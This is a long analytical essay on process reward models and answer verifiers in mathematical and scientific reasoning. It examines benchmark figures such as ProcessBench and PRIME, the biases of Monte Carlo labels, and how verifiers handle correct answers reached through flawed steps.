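Advani reports a kappa of 0.657 between judges on 500 steps, but this doesn't show that their verdicts are correct, because judges that share a mistaken standard can also agree well. He chose the 0.8 threshold as the best balance between catching flaws and avoiding false alarms, but doesn't describe any human verdicts that could show which alarms were false. The 50–69% is best read as the percentage of correct outputs that scored poorly under this procedure. Many of these outputs may contain real errors, but the figure isn't comparable with a false-positive share based on human marking.

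### What difficulty, the model and the marking rule contribute

The evidence is strongest for an effect of problem difficulty. Zheng and colleagues used the same marking rule throughout and found a higher false-positive share on harder problems for every model they used. They excluded four less accurate models from the two Olympiad-level sets, so weaker models cannot explain the rise. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they kept the policy model and reward model fixed.

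Harder problems also have longer solutions, with more places to go wrong, but length explains only a small part of the rise in the share of right answers reached through an error. Solutions average about five steps on GSM8K and eight on Omni-MATH. If each step were equally likely to fail in both sets, a share of 3.5% on GSM8K would imply only about 5.5% on Omni-MATH. Wang and colleagues found that false-positive solutions, which reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, were about 60% longer on MATH and 20% longer on AIME than the average solution with a right answer. But false-positive solutions were shorter on Omni-MATH than on AIME, even though their share was higher on Omni-MATH.

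The effect of the model is less clear. In the Microsoft study, the general-purpose Llama models had higher shares on AIME than the mathematical Qwen models, and Llama-3.1-70B did worse than a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. That comparison may favor Qwen, because the ORM came from the Qwen2.5-Math family and may have been better at choosing among Qwen solutions. Zheng and colleagues found no model with a notably higher share, but they had only about 60 right answers per model in each Olympiad-level set, too few to detect a moderate difference.

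All these policy models are also old, so the 2024 shares should not be taken as estimates for current models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 answers 97% of AIME questions correctly, and *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) finds that the gap between right answers and right reasoning is smaller for the best and largest models.

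The marking rule can affect how many right answers are judged flawed as much as the difficulty of the problems does. Wang and colleagues checked a model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 and found reasoning errors in only 2 of 69 right answers on AIME. Many of its final write-ups left out critical details, though, which a stricter grader could have counted as jumps in reasoning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, required every step to follow from what came before and rejected about half of 117 right answers by DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model. The two studies also used different problems, which may explain some of the difference.

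The effects of difficulty and the marking rule are hard to separate because some Olympiad problems are much easier to answer than to prove. *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri et al., 2025) gives the example of finding every function f for which f(x² − y²) = xf(x) − yf(y). A model tries f(x) = kx, checks that it works and gives it as the answer. The answer is right and the check is valid, but the model has not shown that no other function works. An annotator who looks only for false statements might accept this solution, while one who expects a proof would reject it. ProcessBench counts missing justification as an error, so some of the rise between MATH and Omni-MATH may come from unproved answers rather than false steps. Its annotators did not have to record the type of error, so it is impossible to tell from the published shares how much of the rise this explains.

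## Eleven process reward models tested on correct answers with wrong steps

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng et al., January 2025) reports the exact-step accuracy of eleven PRMs on ProcessBench's 521 false-positive solutions. A PRM succeeded only if the first step it flagged was the one the experts had marked. Most of the Qwen researchers who built ProcessBench also worked on this paper.

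Four of the PRMs learned from Monte Carlo labels: Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, two RLHFlow models, and a Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd, an open dataset of such labels. The two EurusPRM models derive their step scores from an ORM. The developer Skywork released two more PRMs. The Qwen researchers also trained one model on the human labels in PRM800K and two, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 72B, on their own filtered data.

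| PRM | Exact-step accuracy, average of the four sets | Exact-step accuracy, all 521 solutions together | Sound OlympiadBench solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | 3.8% | 3.6% | 93.8% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 9.7% | 11.7% | 51.0% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 11.4% | 10.0% | 43.1% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 13.9% | 14.0% | 71.1% |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 23.5% | 21.1% | 19.8% |
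| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 26.4% | 17.9% | 26.0% |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 27.4% | 21.5% | 18.0% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 27.8% | 16.5% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 38.2% | 33.4% | 87.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 53.9% | 55.7% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 58.1% | 65.6% | 82.0% |

The paper averages the scores on the four sets, so the seven GSM8K solutions count as much as the 259 from Omni-MATH. Finding one more error in GSM8K raises the average by 3.6 points, while finding one more in Omni-MATH raises it by 0.1. The figures here for all 521 solutions are calculated from the paper's percentages and the size of each set. Skywork-PRM-7B has the fourth-best average mainly because it found four of the seven GSM8K errors. Over all 521 solutions it found 86 errors, fewer than either EurusPRM model. The 72B Qwen model does better over all 521 solutions than on the average, because it found only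 two of the seven GSM8K errors.

The top three models rank in the same order either way. Even the best model failed to identify the wrong step in about a third of the solutions.

### Whether a low score means acceptance

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most PRMs give high scores to false-positive solutions. Exact-step accuracy can't establish this by itself, because a PRM fails whether it flags nothing or flags a valid step before the error.

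Skywork-PRM-7B accepts only 31.9% of the sound OlympiadBench solutions and flags at least one step in the rest. It probably also flags a step in most of the false-positive solutions in that set, so its score of 14.3% on them is probably due mostly to flagging the wrong step. On Omni-MATH, where solutions average about eight steps, a model that flagged one step at random would be right about 12.5% of the time. Five of the eleven PRMs score between 10% and 15% there.

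The Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd, by contrast, accepts 93.8% of sound solutions on OlympiadBench and 95.0% on Omni-MATH, but finds the error in only 4.3% and 1.2% of the false-positive solutions. It rarely flags any step in a sound solution, so its failures are unlikely to come from flagging too early, and "tolerance" is a fair description here.

Tests on other data also show both kinds of failure. In *PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o rewrote correct solutions from PRM800K to contain wrong steps. RLHFlow's DeepSeek-based PRM accepted 95.0% of the valid steps but rejected only 13.0% of the wrong ones. Skywork's 7B model accepted only 30.1% of the valid steps and rejected 79.7% of the wrong ones. The paper gives two very different overall scores for the Skywork model, 36.2 and 65.1, so the model's exact figures are doubtful, but its strong tendency to reject steps agrees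 with the OlympiadBench result.

A solution passes only if the PRM accepts every step. If its mistakes were independent, a PRM that accepts 95% of valid steps would reject about a third of sound eight-step solutions. A PRM can therefore miss most errors and still reject many sound solutions.

*LSR-Ben* (2026), a test of logical and scientific reasoning, separates the two failures by recording how often a model flags a step before the first error in a flawed solution and how often it accepts the earlier steps but misses the error itself. Among the better models, PRMs tended to overlook errors, while general language models tended to flag too many. That pattern fits Qwen's own PRMs better than Skywork's. The same breakdown for the 521 solutions would show how much of each score comes from tolerance.

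Researchers who use ProcessBench tune the threshold on GSM8K, which may also add false alarms. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) uses GSM8K to choose both the threshold and the quantity to compare with it, such as the change in score from one step to the next. If valid steps tend to score lower on harder problems, a threshold that suits school problems will reject many valid steps on the harder ones.

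### Wrong answers compared with right answers

If a right answer makes PRMs more lenient, they should find errors more often in solutions with wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues don't report that comparison, but it can be calculated from their figures. Each of the three harder sets has 500 flawed solutions with wrong answers, plus the false-positive ones. On MATH, for example, the model trained on Math-Shepherd found the first error in 18.9% of all 594 flawed solutions, or about 112. Nine of those were false-positive solutions, which leaves 103 of the 500 with wrong answers, or 21%.

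| PRM | MATH: wrong answer / right answer | OlympiadBench: wrong / right | Omni-MATH: wrong / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | 21% / 10% | 8% / 4% | 5% / 1% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 47% / 27% | 19% / 14% | 14% / 13% |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 38% / 28% | 28% / 18% | 24% / 21% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 48% / 50% | 37% / 32% | 31% / 28% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 68% / 68% | 58% / 48% | 55% / 56% |
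| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 74% / 77% | 70% / 63% | 65% / 64% |

The model trained on Math-Shepherd does about half as well on MATH when the answer is right, and Skywork-PRM-7B also drops sharply. The PRM trained on human labels and Qwen's own two PRMs show no drop on MATH and little or none on Omni-MATH. All three do somewhat worse on the false-positive solutions from OlympiadBench. There are only 161 of those solutions, so chance could account for much of the difference, although the 10-point drop for the 7B model is near the limit of what chance would normally produce.

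These models score each step from the problem and the text up to that step. Unless the error is in the last step, a PRM has therefore scored it before the final answer appears, so the presence of the right answer in the input can't by itself explain the drop. The drop may occur because errors that allow a right answer are subtler, or because the PRM is estimating the solution's chance of success, which is higher after such errors.

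The PRM trained on human labels does slightly better on the false-positive solutions from MATH. If subtlety were the main cause, it should do worse on them too, so the result favours the second explanation, at least for this set. The result is also encouraging for PRM800K, because its errors come mostly from solutions with wrong answers, and what the model learned from them seems to carry over to solutions with right answers.

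A more recent test measures acceptance directly, using solutions with deliberately introduced logical flaws. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B detected 93.8% of flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of those with right answers, a drop of 26 points. It accepted 79.3% of the sound solutions. The table above shows no drop for the same model on MATH.

The kind of flaw probably explains much of the difference. Among the flawed solutions with right answers, the PRM rejected 91% of those with circular reasoning, close to its rate for wrong answers, but only 49% of those with missing steps. A missing step may leave no false statement for the model to score. The model rejects only about 21% of sound solutions, so it does respond to missing steps, though unreliably. The paper's description of 49% as essentially chance level is therefore too harsh.

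### How Monte Carlo labels mark wrong steps as correct

Employing people to label steps is expensive, so many developers label each step by having a model continue from it and checking the final answers. Zhang and colleagues started this way. They collected about 500,000 problems with reference answers and had Qwen models write six to eight solutions to each. A model then wrote eight continuations from each step. The "hard" label was "correct" if any of the eight reached the reference answer, and the "soft" label was the fraction that did.

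If each continuation from a wrong step has probability p of still reaching the right answer, the chance that at least one of eight does so is 1 − (1 − p)^8. The wrong step therefore gets a hard label of "correct" 57% of the time when p is 0.1 and 90% of the time when p is 0.25.

For the solution that cancels the 6s in 16/64, p is close to 1, so the invalid step is labeled "correct" nearly every time, and sampling more continuations won't fix the label.

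False-positive solutions are especially likely to contain steps of this kind. If half of all wrong steps had a 2% chance of leading to a right answer and the other half had a 50% chance, about 96% of the wrong steps that did lead to one would come from the second group. Labeling from eight continuations would mark a step in that group correct more than 99% of the time. Monte Carlo labels are therefore least reliable on the solutions that could train a PRM to distinguish valid reasoning from a right answer.

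The method also makes the opposite mistake. A valid step on a hard problem may have a success rate of only 0.1, because the model often fails later on. By the same formula, the hard label marks this step as wrong 43% of the time. The continuations alone do not distinguish it from an invalid step with the same p. These mistakes accumulate over a solution. If p stayed at 0.25 for five valid steps, at least one of them would be labeled wrong in about 41% of cases.

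This may explain why PRMs trained on such labels flag so many sound solutions to hard problems. The score falls as the chance of success falls, even when every step is valid. Zhang and colleagues' PRM with hard Monte Carlo labels accepted 90.2% of sound solutions on GSM8K but only 28.0% on OlympiadBench. But Monte Carlo labels don't always have this effect, since their model trained on the Math-Shepherd data accepted over 93% of sound solutions in every set. The paper does not explain why the two datasets led to opposite kinds of failure.

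A stricter rule for the label accepts fewer wrong steps but rejects more valid ones. If a developer required at least four of eight continuations to succeed, a wrong step with p = 0.1 would pass less than 1% of the time, but a valid step with p = 0.25 would pass only 11% of the time. Zhang and colleagues raised the threshold one eighth at a time and found that results got steadily worse. They advise developers who must rely on these labels to count a step as wrong only if all eight continuations fail.

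Under that rule, when a wrong step with p = 0.1 is labelled "correct", the label would depend on a single success two thirds of the time. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), a study of PRMs that also read images, finds that steps with so few successes behave like steps with reversed labels and harm training. The few continuations that succeed often do so by accident, for instance when the model later corrects itself. This is consistent with the advice of Zhang and colleagues, because raising the threshold relabels all of these steps as wrong, including the valid ones. Leaving these steps out of the training data would avoid both labelling wrong steps as correct and labelling valid steps as wrong.

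### The same solutions with different labels

To see how much the labels matter, Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on four datasets. Two of these contained the same 860,000 solutions, one with Monte Carlo labels and the other with labels from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general language model they prompted to check each step. The other two were Math-Shepherd and PRM800K.

| Labels | Solutions | Combined ProcessBench score | First error found in flawed OlympiadBench solutions | Sound OlympiadBench solutions accepted |
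|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 7.4% | 93.8% |
| Monte Carlo (Qwen) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 12.7% | 41.3% |
| Language model (Qwen) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 24.7% | 97.1% |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 35.7% | 87.3% |

The two Qwen datasets give the most controlled comparison because only their labels differ. On OlympiadBench, replacing the Monte Carlo labels with the language model's judgements doubled the share of errors found and more than doubled the share of sound solutions accepted. Changing the Monte Carlo model's threshold could not have improved both, because a stricter PRM finds more errors but also rejects more sound solutions.

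On GSM8K, the Monte Carlo labels scored highest, at 74.0, compared with 68.2 for human labels and 60.9 for the language model's labels. In school problems, errors seldom lead to right answers and models seldom fail after valid steps, so whether the continuations reach the right answer is a good guide to whether a step is valid.

The PRM trained on human labels got the best result with the fewest solutions. It was also the best on the two Olympiad-level sets, even though the labels cover only MATH problems. This comparison is less controlled than the one between the Qwen datasets, because a different model wrote the PRM800K solutions and people stopped labelling at the first error.

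Later work confirms that a PRM trained on plain Monte Carlo labels scores poorly. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* reports 30.4 for its own version, and *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) reports 27.7. The second paper also finds that labels based on how far a step moves the model towards the reference answer are better at ranking valid steps above invalid ones. These labels still depend on the answer, so cancelling the 6s could earn a high rating because it moves the solution straight to 1/4.

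Developers had long missed the weakness because they mostly judged PRMs by Best-of-N, which counts a solution with a correct answer as a success even if its steps are wrong. The Qwen researchers' PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels had the best of the four Best-of-N results, while the one trained on human labels had one of the two worst. Across seven PRMs, Song and colleagues found almost no relation between Best-of-N results and results on step-level tests, with a rank correlation of −0.05.

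### Keeping only the labels that agree

Monte Carlo labels and a language model's judgements are wrong for different reasons, so Zhang and colleagues combined them. They kept a solution only if both methods placed the first error at the same step or both found none. This consensus filtering kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. The PRM trained on the solutions it kept did much better on ProcessBench than the one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as the one trained on all the language model's labels.

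For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 72B, the researchers applied the filter to three million solutions and kept about half. They trained on hard labels because soft labels performed clearly worse after filtering. A valid step with a success rate of 0.6, for example, gets a soft label of 0.6, which makes it harder to distinguish from an invalid step. Before filtering, the two kinds of label performed about equally well, probably because there was so much other noise.

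The filter removes many mislabelled false-positive solutions but does not correct their labels. If the language model marks step 2 as wrong because of the cancelled 6s, but the continuations mark it as correct, the filter discards the solution. The solution could stay with the right label only if all eight continuations from the wrong step failed, which happens 10% of the time at p = 0.25 and almost never when p is close to 1. If the language model misses the error, both methods label the solution as correct, and it stays in the training data with the wrong label.

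The filtered data should therefore contain few correctly labelled false-positive solutions. Qwen's two PRMs nevertheless outperform all the others on this subset, and on MATH they do no worse than on solutions with wrong answers. As with PRM800K, they must have learned mainly from errors that led to wrong answers.

The 7B PRM also outperforms Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the language model that helped label its data, finding the first error in 68.0% of flawed MATH solutions compared with 46.3%. The paper doesn't separate the effect of the filter from that of the extra data, but the amount of data probably matters a lot, since the smaller filtered set had only matched the language model's labels.

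The test may favour Qwen's PRMs a little. Qwen models wrote both the PRMs' training solutions and many of the solutions in ProcessBench, so the PRMs were scoring a familiar style. This familiarity can't explain the whole lead, because the Qwen models trained on Math-Shepherd and PRM800K labels started from the same 7B model and did much worse. However, those two were trained on other models' solutions.

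### Low scores on the final step

Zhang and colleagues also looked at which step each PRM scored lowest, since that score largely determines the response's overall score when a developer combines step scores by taking their minimum or product. For both EurusPRM models, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B, the lowest score fell on the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of responses. The share was much lower for Qwen's own PRMs.

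The researchers take this as evidence that the PRMs have shifted from scoring reasoning towards scoring answers, and that developers caused the shift by optimising for Best-of-N. The pattern fits the first claim. If a wrong step scores 0.7 and a wrong final answer scores 0.2, the answer's score determines whether the solution passes. In a false-positive solution the final answer is right, so its score doesn't lower the minimum to 0.2 and the solution may pass.

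The evidence for the second part is weaker. A model that estimates the chance of success would behave like this from the start, because its estimate can be most certain at the end, once the answer is written. Monte Carlo labels train a PRM to make this estimate, whether or not anyone later selects it by Best-of-N. Some low final scores are also justified, because the solution may go wrong at the last step.

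Zhang and colleagues argue that with Monte Carlo training, the final step's score should stand for the whole solution because it already estimates the chance of a right answer, and they report better Best-of-N results with it. In their appendix, however, the final step's score did slightly worse than the product of all the step scores for Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and both RLHFlow models. A final score near 1 for the solution with the cancelled 6s would also not reveal the error.

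The researchers also tested an ORM, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, by giving it each solution one step at a time and using its scores to locate errors. Its combined ProcessBench score was 38.9, higher than those of both EurusPRM models, both RLHFlow models and Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B. On this test, these PRMs' step scores were no more useful than those of a model designed to score whole solutions. The ORM is about ten times their size, though, so the comparison doesn't show that outcome training is better.

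### Reducing the noise in the labels

When a continuation from a wrong step reaches the right answer, it is often because a later step corrects the mistake. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* removes this source of error by counting such continuations as failures for the step that was corrected. To identify them, a language model reads each continuation that reached the right answer and checks whether a later step explicitly revises the step in question.

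The researchers compared the resulting labels with human labels from PRM800K. With plain Monte Carlo labelling, between 61% and 67% of the labels were correct, depending on which model wrote the continuations. A larger model did not help, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 14B-Instruct tied for the lowest accuracy. Stronger models may be better at recovering from a mistake, which would explain this result. When a 7B model checked for self-correction, accuracy rose to between 67% and 69%.

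About a third of the labels were still wrong, so the second stage revises labels during training. The researchers train a PRM, use it to score its own training data, and replace a label with the PRM's score wherever the two differ by more than a threshold. They then retrain and repeat, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.1. This works only if the PRM is usually right when its score differs greatly from the label. A wrong label stays unchanged if the PRM makes the same mistake.

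The combined ProcessBench score rose from 30.4 with plain Monte Carlo labels to 44.3 after the check for self-correction (the paper's own accuracies imply about 47), then to 57.4 after the repeated relabelling. Nearly all the gain came from finding more errors. On OlympiadBench, the share of errors found rose from 12.6% to 35.8%, while the share of sound solutions accepted stayed at about 60%. The final model scores well below Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's 73.5, but it was trained on 128,000 solutions, compared with 1.5 million for the Qwen model. These are combined scores, so they don't show whether the PRM improved on the 521 false-positive solutions.

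The check has an important gap for false-positive solutions because it looks for a later step that revises the error, and there may not be one. In the solution with the cancelled 6s, the continuation just states the answer, so it still counts as a success. One of the paper's own examples shows how easily such slips pass. In converting 212 from base 3, the solution as printed has 2 × 3² + 1 × 3 + 1 = 18 + 3 + 2 = 23, where the last 1 on the left should be a 2. The paper calls the step correct and criticises the Monte Carlo PRM for giving it only 40.3 out of 100, while the improved models gave it about 90. If the slip was in the original solution and not a misprint, the low score was arguably the better one.

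Even accurate step labels can train a PRM to accept wrong steps if most of the labels are positive. In PRM800K, 73.1% of step labels are "correct", although only 14.2% of full solutions are, because a solution usually contains several valid steps before its first error. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary training, which treats each label separately, amplifies this imbalance. It reports that Qwen's 7B PRM accepts 95.4% of valid steps in PRMBENCH but rejects only 30.7% of wrong ones.

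Their remedy, PRISM, trains on pairs of steps, one valid and one invalid, that could follow the same partial solution. The loss is −log σ(r₊ − r₋), where r₊ and r₋ are the scores of the valid and invalid steps, and σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is large whenever the invalid step scores as high as the valid one, regardless of how common positive labels are in the data.

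PRM800K yields only about 26,000 such pairs. To get more, Agrawal and colleagues took a later step from the same solution and used it as an invalid next step. For instance, the roots of a quadratic equation may be correct but not yet follow if the simplification is missing. This increased the number of pairs to about 220,000, and the share of wrong steps that the PRM accepted on *PRMBENCH* fell from 69.3% to 47.1%. The extra pairs may especially help with false-positive solutions that skip steps, on which Qwen's PRM did so poorly in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*. But they could also teach a PRM to reject a short solution that an expert would accept.

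### Solutions that correct themselves

All these labels, like those of Jia and colleagues, treat a solution as finished once it contains an error. This works when later steps build on the mistake, but not when the model notices the mistake and starts again, as newer reasoning models often do.

*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes error propagation, where later steps build on a mistake, from error cessation, where the solution stops relying on it. A language model labelled 1.7 million samples this way, and the 7B PRM trained on them did better than PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels. The distinction is the right one for false-positive solutions because it separates errors that the answer depends on, such as the cancelled 6s, from slips that are later corrected.

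*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds the distinction into the PRM itself. For each step, the model predicts the probability that the step introduces an error into valid reasoning ("break") and the probability that it resolves an earlier error ("repair"). If the reasoning was valid before the step with probability v, it is valid afterwards with probability v × (1 − break) + (1 − v) × repair.

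The step scores in the fraction example, 0.95, 0.10 and 0.90, can be read as the probabilities that each step does not break the reasoning. If no step repairs an earlier error, the probability that the reasoning is sound at the end is their product, 0.0855. A fourth step could discard the cancellation and divide 16 and 64 by 16 instead. If that step has a 0.9 probability of repairing the reasoning and no chance of adding an error, the probability rises to about 0.91. The PRM can therefore penalise step 2 and still accept the corrected argument.

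Gan and colleagues train the model on a fifth of PRM800K and a larger set of solutions labelled only for their final outcome. The outcome label applies to the last state, and training passes its effect back to earlier steps. If a false-positive solution is labelled "correct", the model can fit the label by learning that cancelling the 6s breaks nothing, or that some later step repaired the error. The researchers reduce this risk by using outcome data that a language model has already filtered, but any false positives the filter misses will still have this effect.

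Gan and colleagues' ProcessBench results suggest that outcome labels can supplement human step labels but not replace them. The score was 56.2 with outcome labels alone, 58.3 with step labels alone and 65.8 with both. Fixing the repair probability at zero lowered the score only to 64.5, so most of the benefit did not come from modelling self-correction. There is also little evidence from human labels that the model detects genuine repairs. PRM800K's labels stop at the first error, so the team had another language model, Qwen3-32B, label about 10,000 pairs of steps to check the predictions.

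## The PRIME benchmark: newer verifiers on university science problems

All eleven PRMs tested on ProcessBench specialise in mathematics, and they judge a solution without seeing the right answer. Many developers now train with another kind of verifier, a language model that reads the solution next to the reference answer and gives a verdict on the whole. In PRIME, which appeared in February 2026 and at the ACL conference that July, Wang and colleagues tested 34 verifiers, most of them of this kind, on solutions to university science problems. (*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025) describes an unrelated training method with the same name.)

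### From seven million problems to 2,530 solutions

The team started with more than seven million problems, mostly from textbooks and university exams. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, removed those without a single, checkable answer. Gemini-3-Pro, GPT-5 and Claude-Sonnet-4.5 then tried the rest, and the team kept a problem only if at least one of them reached the textbook's answer. This step removed many misprinted answers, but also problems too hard for all three models. The same three models were later among the verifiers, so they often judged solutions to problems they could solve themselves.

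Several reasoning models each wrote one solution per problem. Eighteen annotators, five each from mathematics, engineering and chemistry and three from biology, gave every solution in the final set two labels. One records whether the final answer is right. The other, the overall label, is positive only if the answer is right and the reasoning is sound and leads to it. The annotators did not mark where the reasoning went wrong, so a verifier still gets credit for rejecting a flawed solution for a bad reason. It would not get that credit if it were scored on exact-step accuracy.

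To join the project, annotators had to score above 80% on a 20-item test in their discipline. A senior inspector checked 50 labels from each batch of 300 and returned the batch if more than 10% of those were problematic. A batch with 15% bad labels would still pass about one time in five. The paper gives no rate of agreement between annotators. If several percent of the labels are wrong, a perfect verifier would score well below 100%, and the best verifiers, at around 88%, may be closer to the highest achievable score than they seem.

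### What 16.98% is a percentage of

Wang and colleagues report that 16.98% of the responses were "lucky guesses", their name for false-positive solutions. This figure fits the finished benchmark, although their introduction presents it as the result of sampling responses to 2,500 problems, which makes it sound like a measure of how often such solutions occur naturally. The accuracies in the paper correspond to 2,527 solutions, three fewer than the stated 2,530, and 429 of 2,527 is 16.98%.

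The denominator therefore includes solutions with wrong answers, so the false-positive share is higher. The paper doesn't state how many solutions had the right answer, but its first version gives each verifier's F1 score, which combines the share of sound solutions it accepts with the share of its accepted solutions that are sound. Together with the accuracies, these scores imply about 1,430 to 1,600 right answers, which puts the false-positive share at roughly 27–30%. That is close to the 32.2% in ProcessBench's OlympiadBench set, although the two benchmarks selected their solutions very differently.

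Mathematics had the largest proportion of false-positive solutions. CompassVerifier's scores imply, for reasons explained below, that these made up at least 21% of the 900 mathematics solutions and less than that in physics, chemistry and biology.

### A filter based on one model's indecision

Before the annotators saw the solutions, GPT-OSS-120B judged each one eight times, considering both the reasoning and the answer. The team discarded a solution if all eight verdicts agreed. If the model accepts a solution with probability q each time, the chance of keeping that solution is 1 − q⁸ − (1 − q)⁸. This is 99% at q = 0.5, 57% at q = 0.9 and 8% at q = 0.99.

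The filter removes clear cases of every kind, so the scores are probably lower than the same verifiers would get on ordinary solutions. It also removes the false-positive solutions that GPT-OSS-120B wrongly accepted all eight times. These are the most dangerous for a developer who uses that model to give rewards, and PRIME can't show how common they are. Readers also can't convert the 16.98% into a rate for unfiltered solutions, because the paper doesn't report how many solutions of each type the filter discarded.

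The comparison between verifiers is also slightly unfair to GPT-OSS-120B. The filtering kept only solutions that GPT-OSS-120B judged correctly at most seven times out of eight, and no other verifier had its failures selected in this way. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied a related filter on language-understanding tests. On one test, most models scored 80–90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after the items that were easy for a strong model had been removed. Scores fell more for models that shared a base with the filtering model, and the ranking of the others changed with the choice of filter. The filter also tended to keep items on which human annotators disagreed. PRIME may have the same problem, since experts could well disagree about the solutions on which a model's verdicts are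 split.

### Answer accuracy and overall accuracy

Wang and colleagues give each verifier two scores. Answer accuracy measures how well the verifier's verdict on the final answer matches the experts' answer label, and overall accuracy measures how well its verdict on the whole solution matches the overall label. For some verifiers, they also report the percentage of the 429 false-positive solutions that the verifier rejected.

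| Verifier | Answer accuracy | Overall accuracy | False-positive solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (rule-based) | 67.71% | 65.93% | 44.8% (calculated) |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 88.68% | 73.29% | 4.66% |
| SCI-Verifier-4B | 88.17% | 74.28% | 9.09% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.43% | 75.23% | 22.14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.77% | 77.32% | 29.37% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 89.04% | 79.74% | 36.83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.99% | 81.64% | 45.92% |
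| GPT-5-thinking | 90.15% | 88.09% | not reported |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro-thinking | 91.52% | 88.56% | not reported |

CompassVerifier gives a single verdict, which the team compares with both labels. The labels differ only on the false-positive solutions, where accepting is right by the answer label and wrong by the overall label. CompassVerifier accepted 409 of these solutions and rejected 20. The difference of 389 solutions is 15.39% of the benchmark, which equals the gap between its two scores.

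On the remaining 2,098 solutions, CompassVerifier was right 87% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 89% of the time, so nearly all of the 8-point difference in their overall accuracy comes from false-positive solutions.

Calling CompassVerifier's result a failure would be harsh, because *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for checking final answers and excludes proof questions from its own test set. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) argues that a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive only if the designer wants the reward to reflect valid reasoning, and the same condition determines whether CompassVerifier's 409 acceptances are errors. CompassVerifier misjudges 11% of the solutions when scored against the answer label and 27% when scored against the overall label.

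A verifier can have a small gap without checking the reasoning. Math-Verify, a rule-based program that compares only final answers, has a gap of under two points. By the same arithmetic, it rejected about 192 of the 429 false-positive solutions, nearly as many as GPT-OSS-120B. It did so because it often fails to match a correct answer in an unfamiliar format. For the same reason, it accepted no more than about 60% of the sound solutions, while GPT-OSS-120B accepted at least 80%.

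Overall accuracy is harder to inflate in this way. A verifier that judged every final answer perfectly but ignored the reasoning would misjudge only the 429 false-positive solutions, for an overall accuracy of 83.02%. GPT-5-thinking and Gemini-2.5-Pro-thinking score higher, so they must have caught some of those solutions. Gemini's F1 score implies that it caught more than half. GPT-OSS-120B, which the team later used to give rewards, scores just below 83.02%. The top two models differ by about 12 solutions, which is too few to rank them.

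### Why thinking before the verdict helps

"Thinking" models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. With thinking, Claude-Sonnet-4.5's overall score rises from 76.97% to 85.99%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 77.13% to 87.02%. Their answer accuracy rises by less than four points, so thinking helps much more with the reasoning than with the answer.

This makes sense because comparing an answer with a reference is easy, while finding a flaw in a derivation may require the verifier to redo a calculation or test a formula on another case. For example, trying radius 3 exposes the error in the solution that used the circumference formula for a circle's area. A model that has to answer at once can do few such checks and may rely on the matching answer.

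The prompt sharpens the contrast between thinking and non-thinking models because it asks for the verdict on the reasoning first, then the verdict on the answer, and a short explanation last. A model without a thinking stage that follows this format gives both verdicts before it has written any analysis. Asking for the explanation first would show how much of the thinking models' advantage comes from their special training and how much comes from having room to write out an analysis before the verdicts.

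Reasoning before answering is also not enough if the verifier was designed for another task. SCI-Verifier was designed to reason first, but its task is to compare answers, and it rejected only 9% of the false-positive solutions. The team ran the specialised verifiers with their official instructions but explicitly asked the general models about the reasoning. Some of the difference between the two groups' results must come from these instructions.

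The prompt doesn't entirely match the experts' standard either. It lists missing steps as an imperfection that doesn't make the reasoning incorrect, whereas the experts required reasoning that correctly derives the answer. A verifier could therefore follow its instructions and lose a point on a solution with a large gap in its reasoning. If a solution shows no working at all, the prompt in the paper's first version counts its process as correct by default, while the prompt in the published version counts it as incorrect. The scores are the same in both versions, so it is unclear which instruction produced them.

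### Training on solutions that pass both checks

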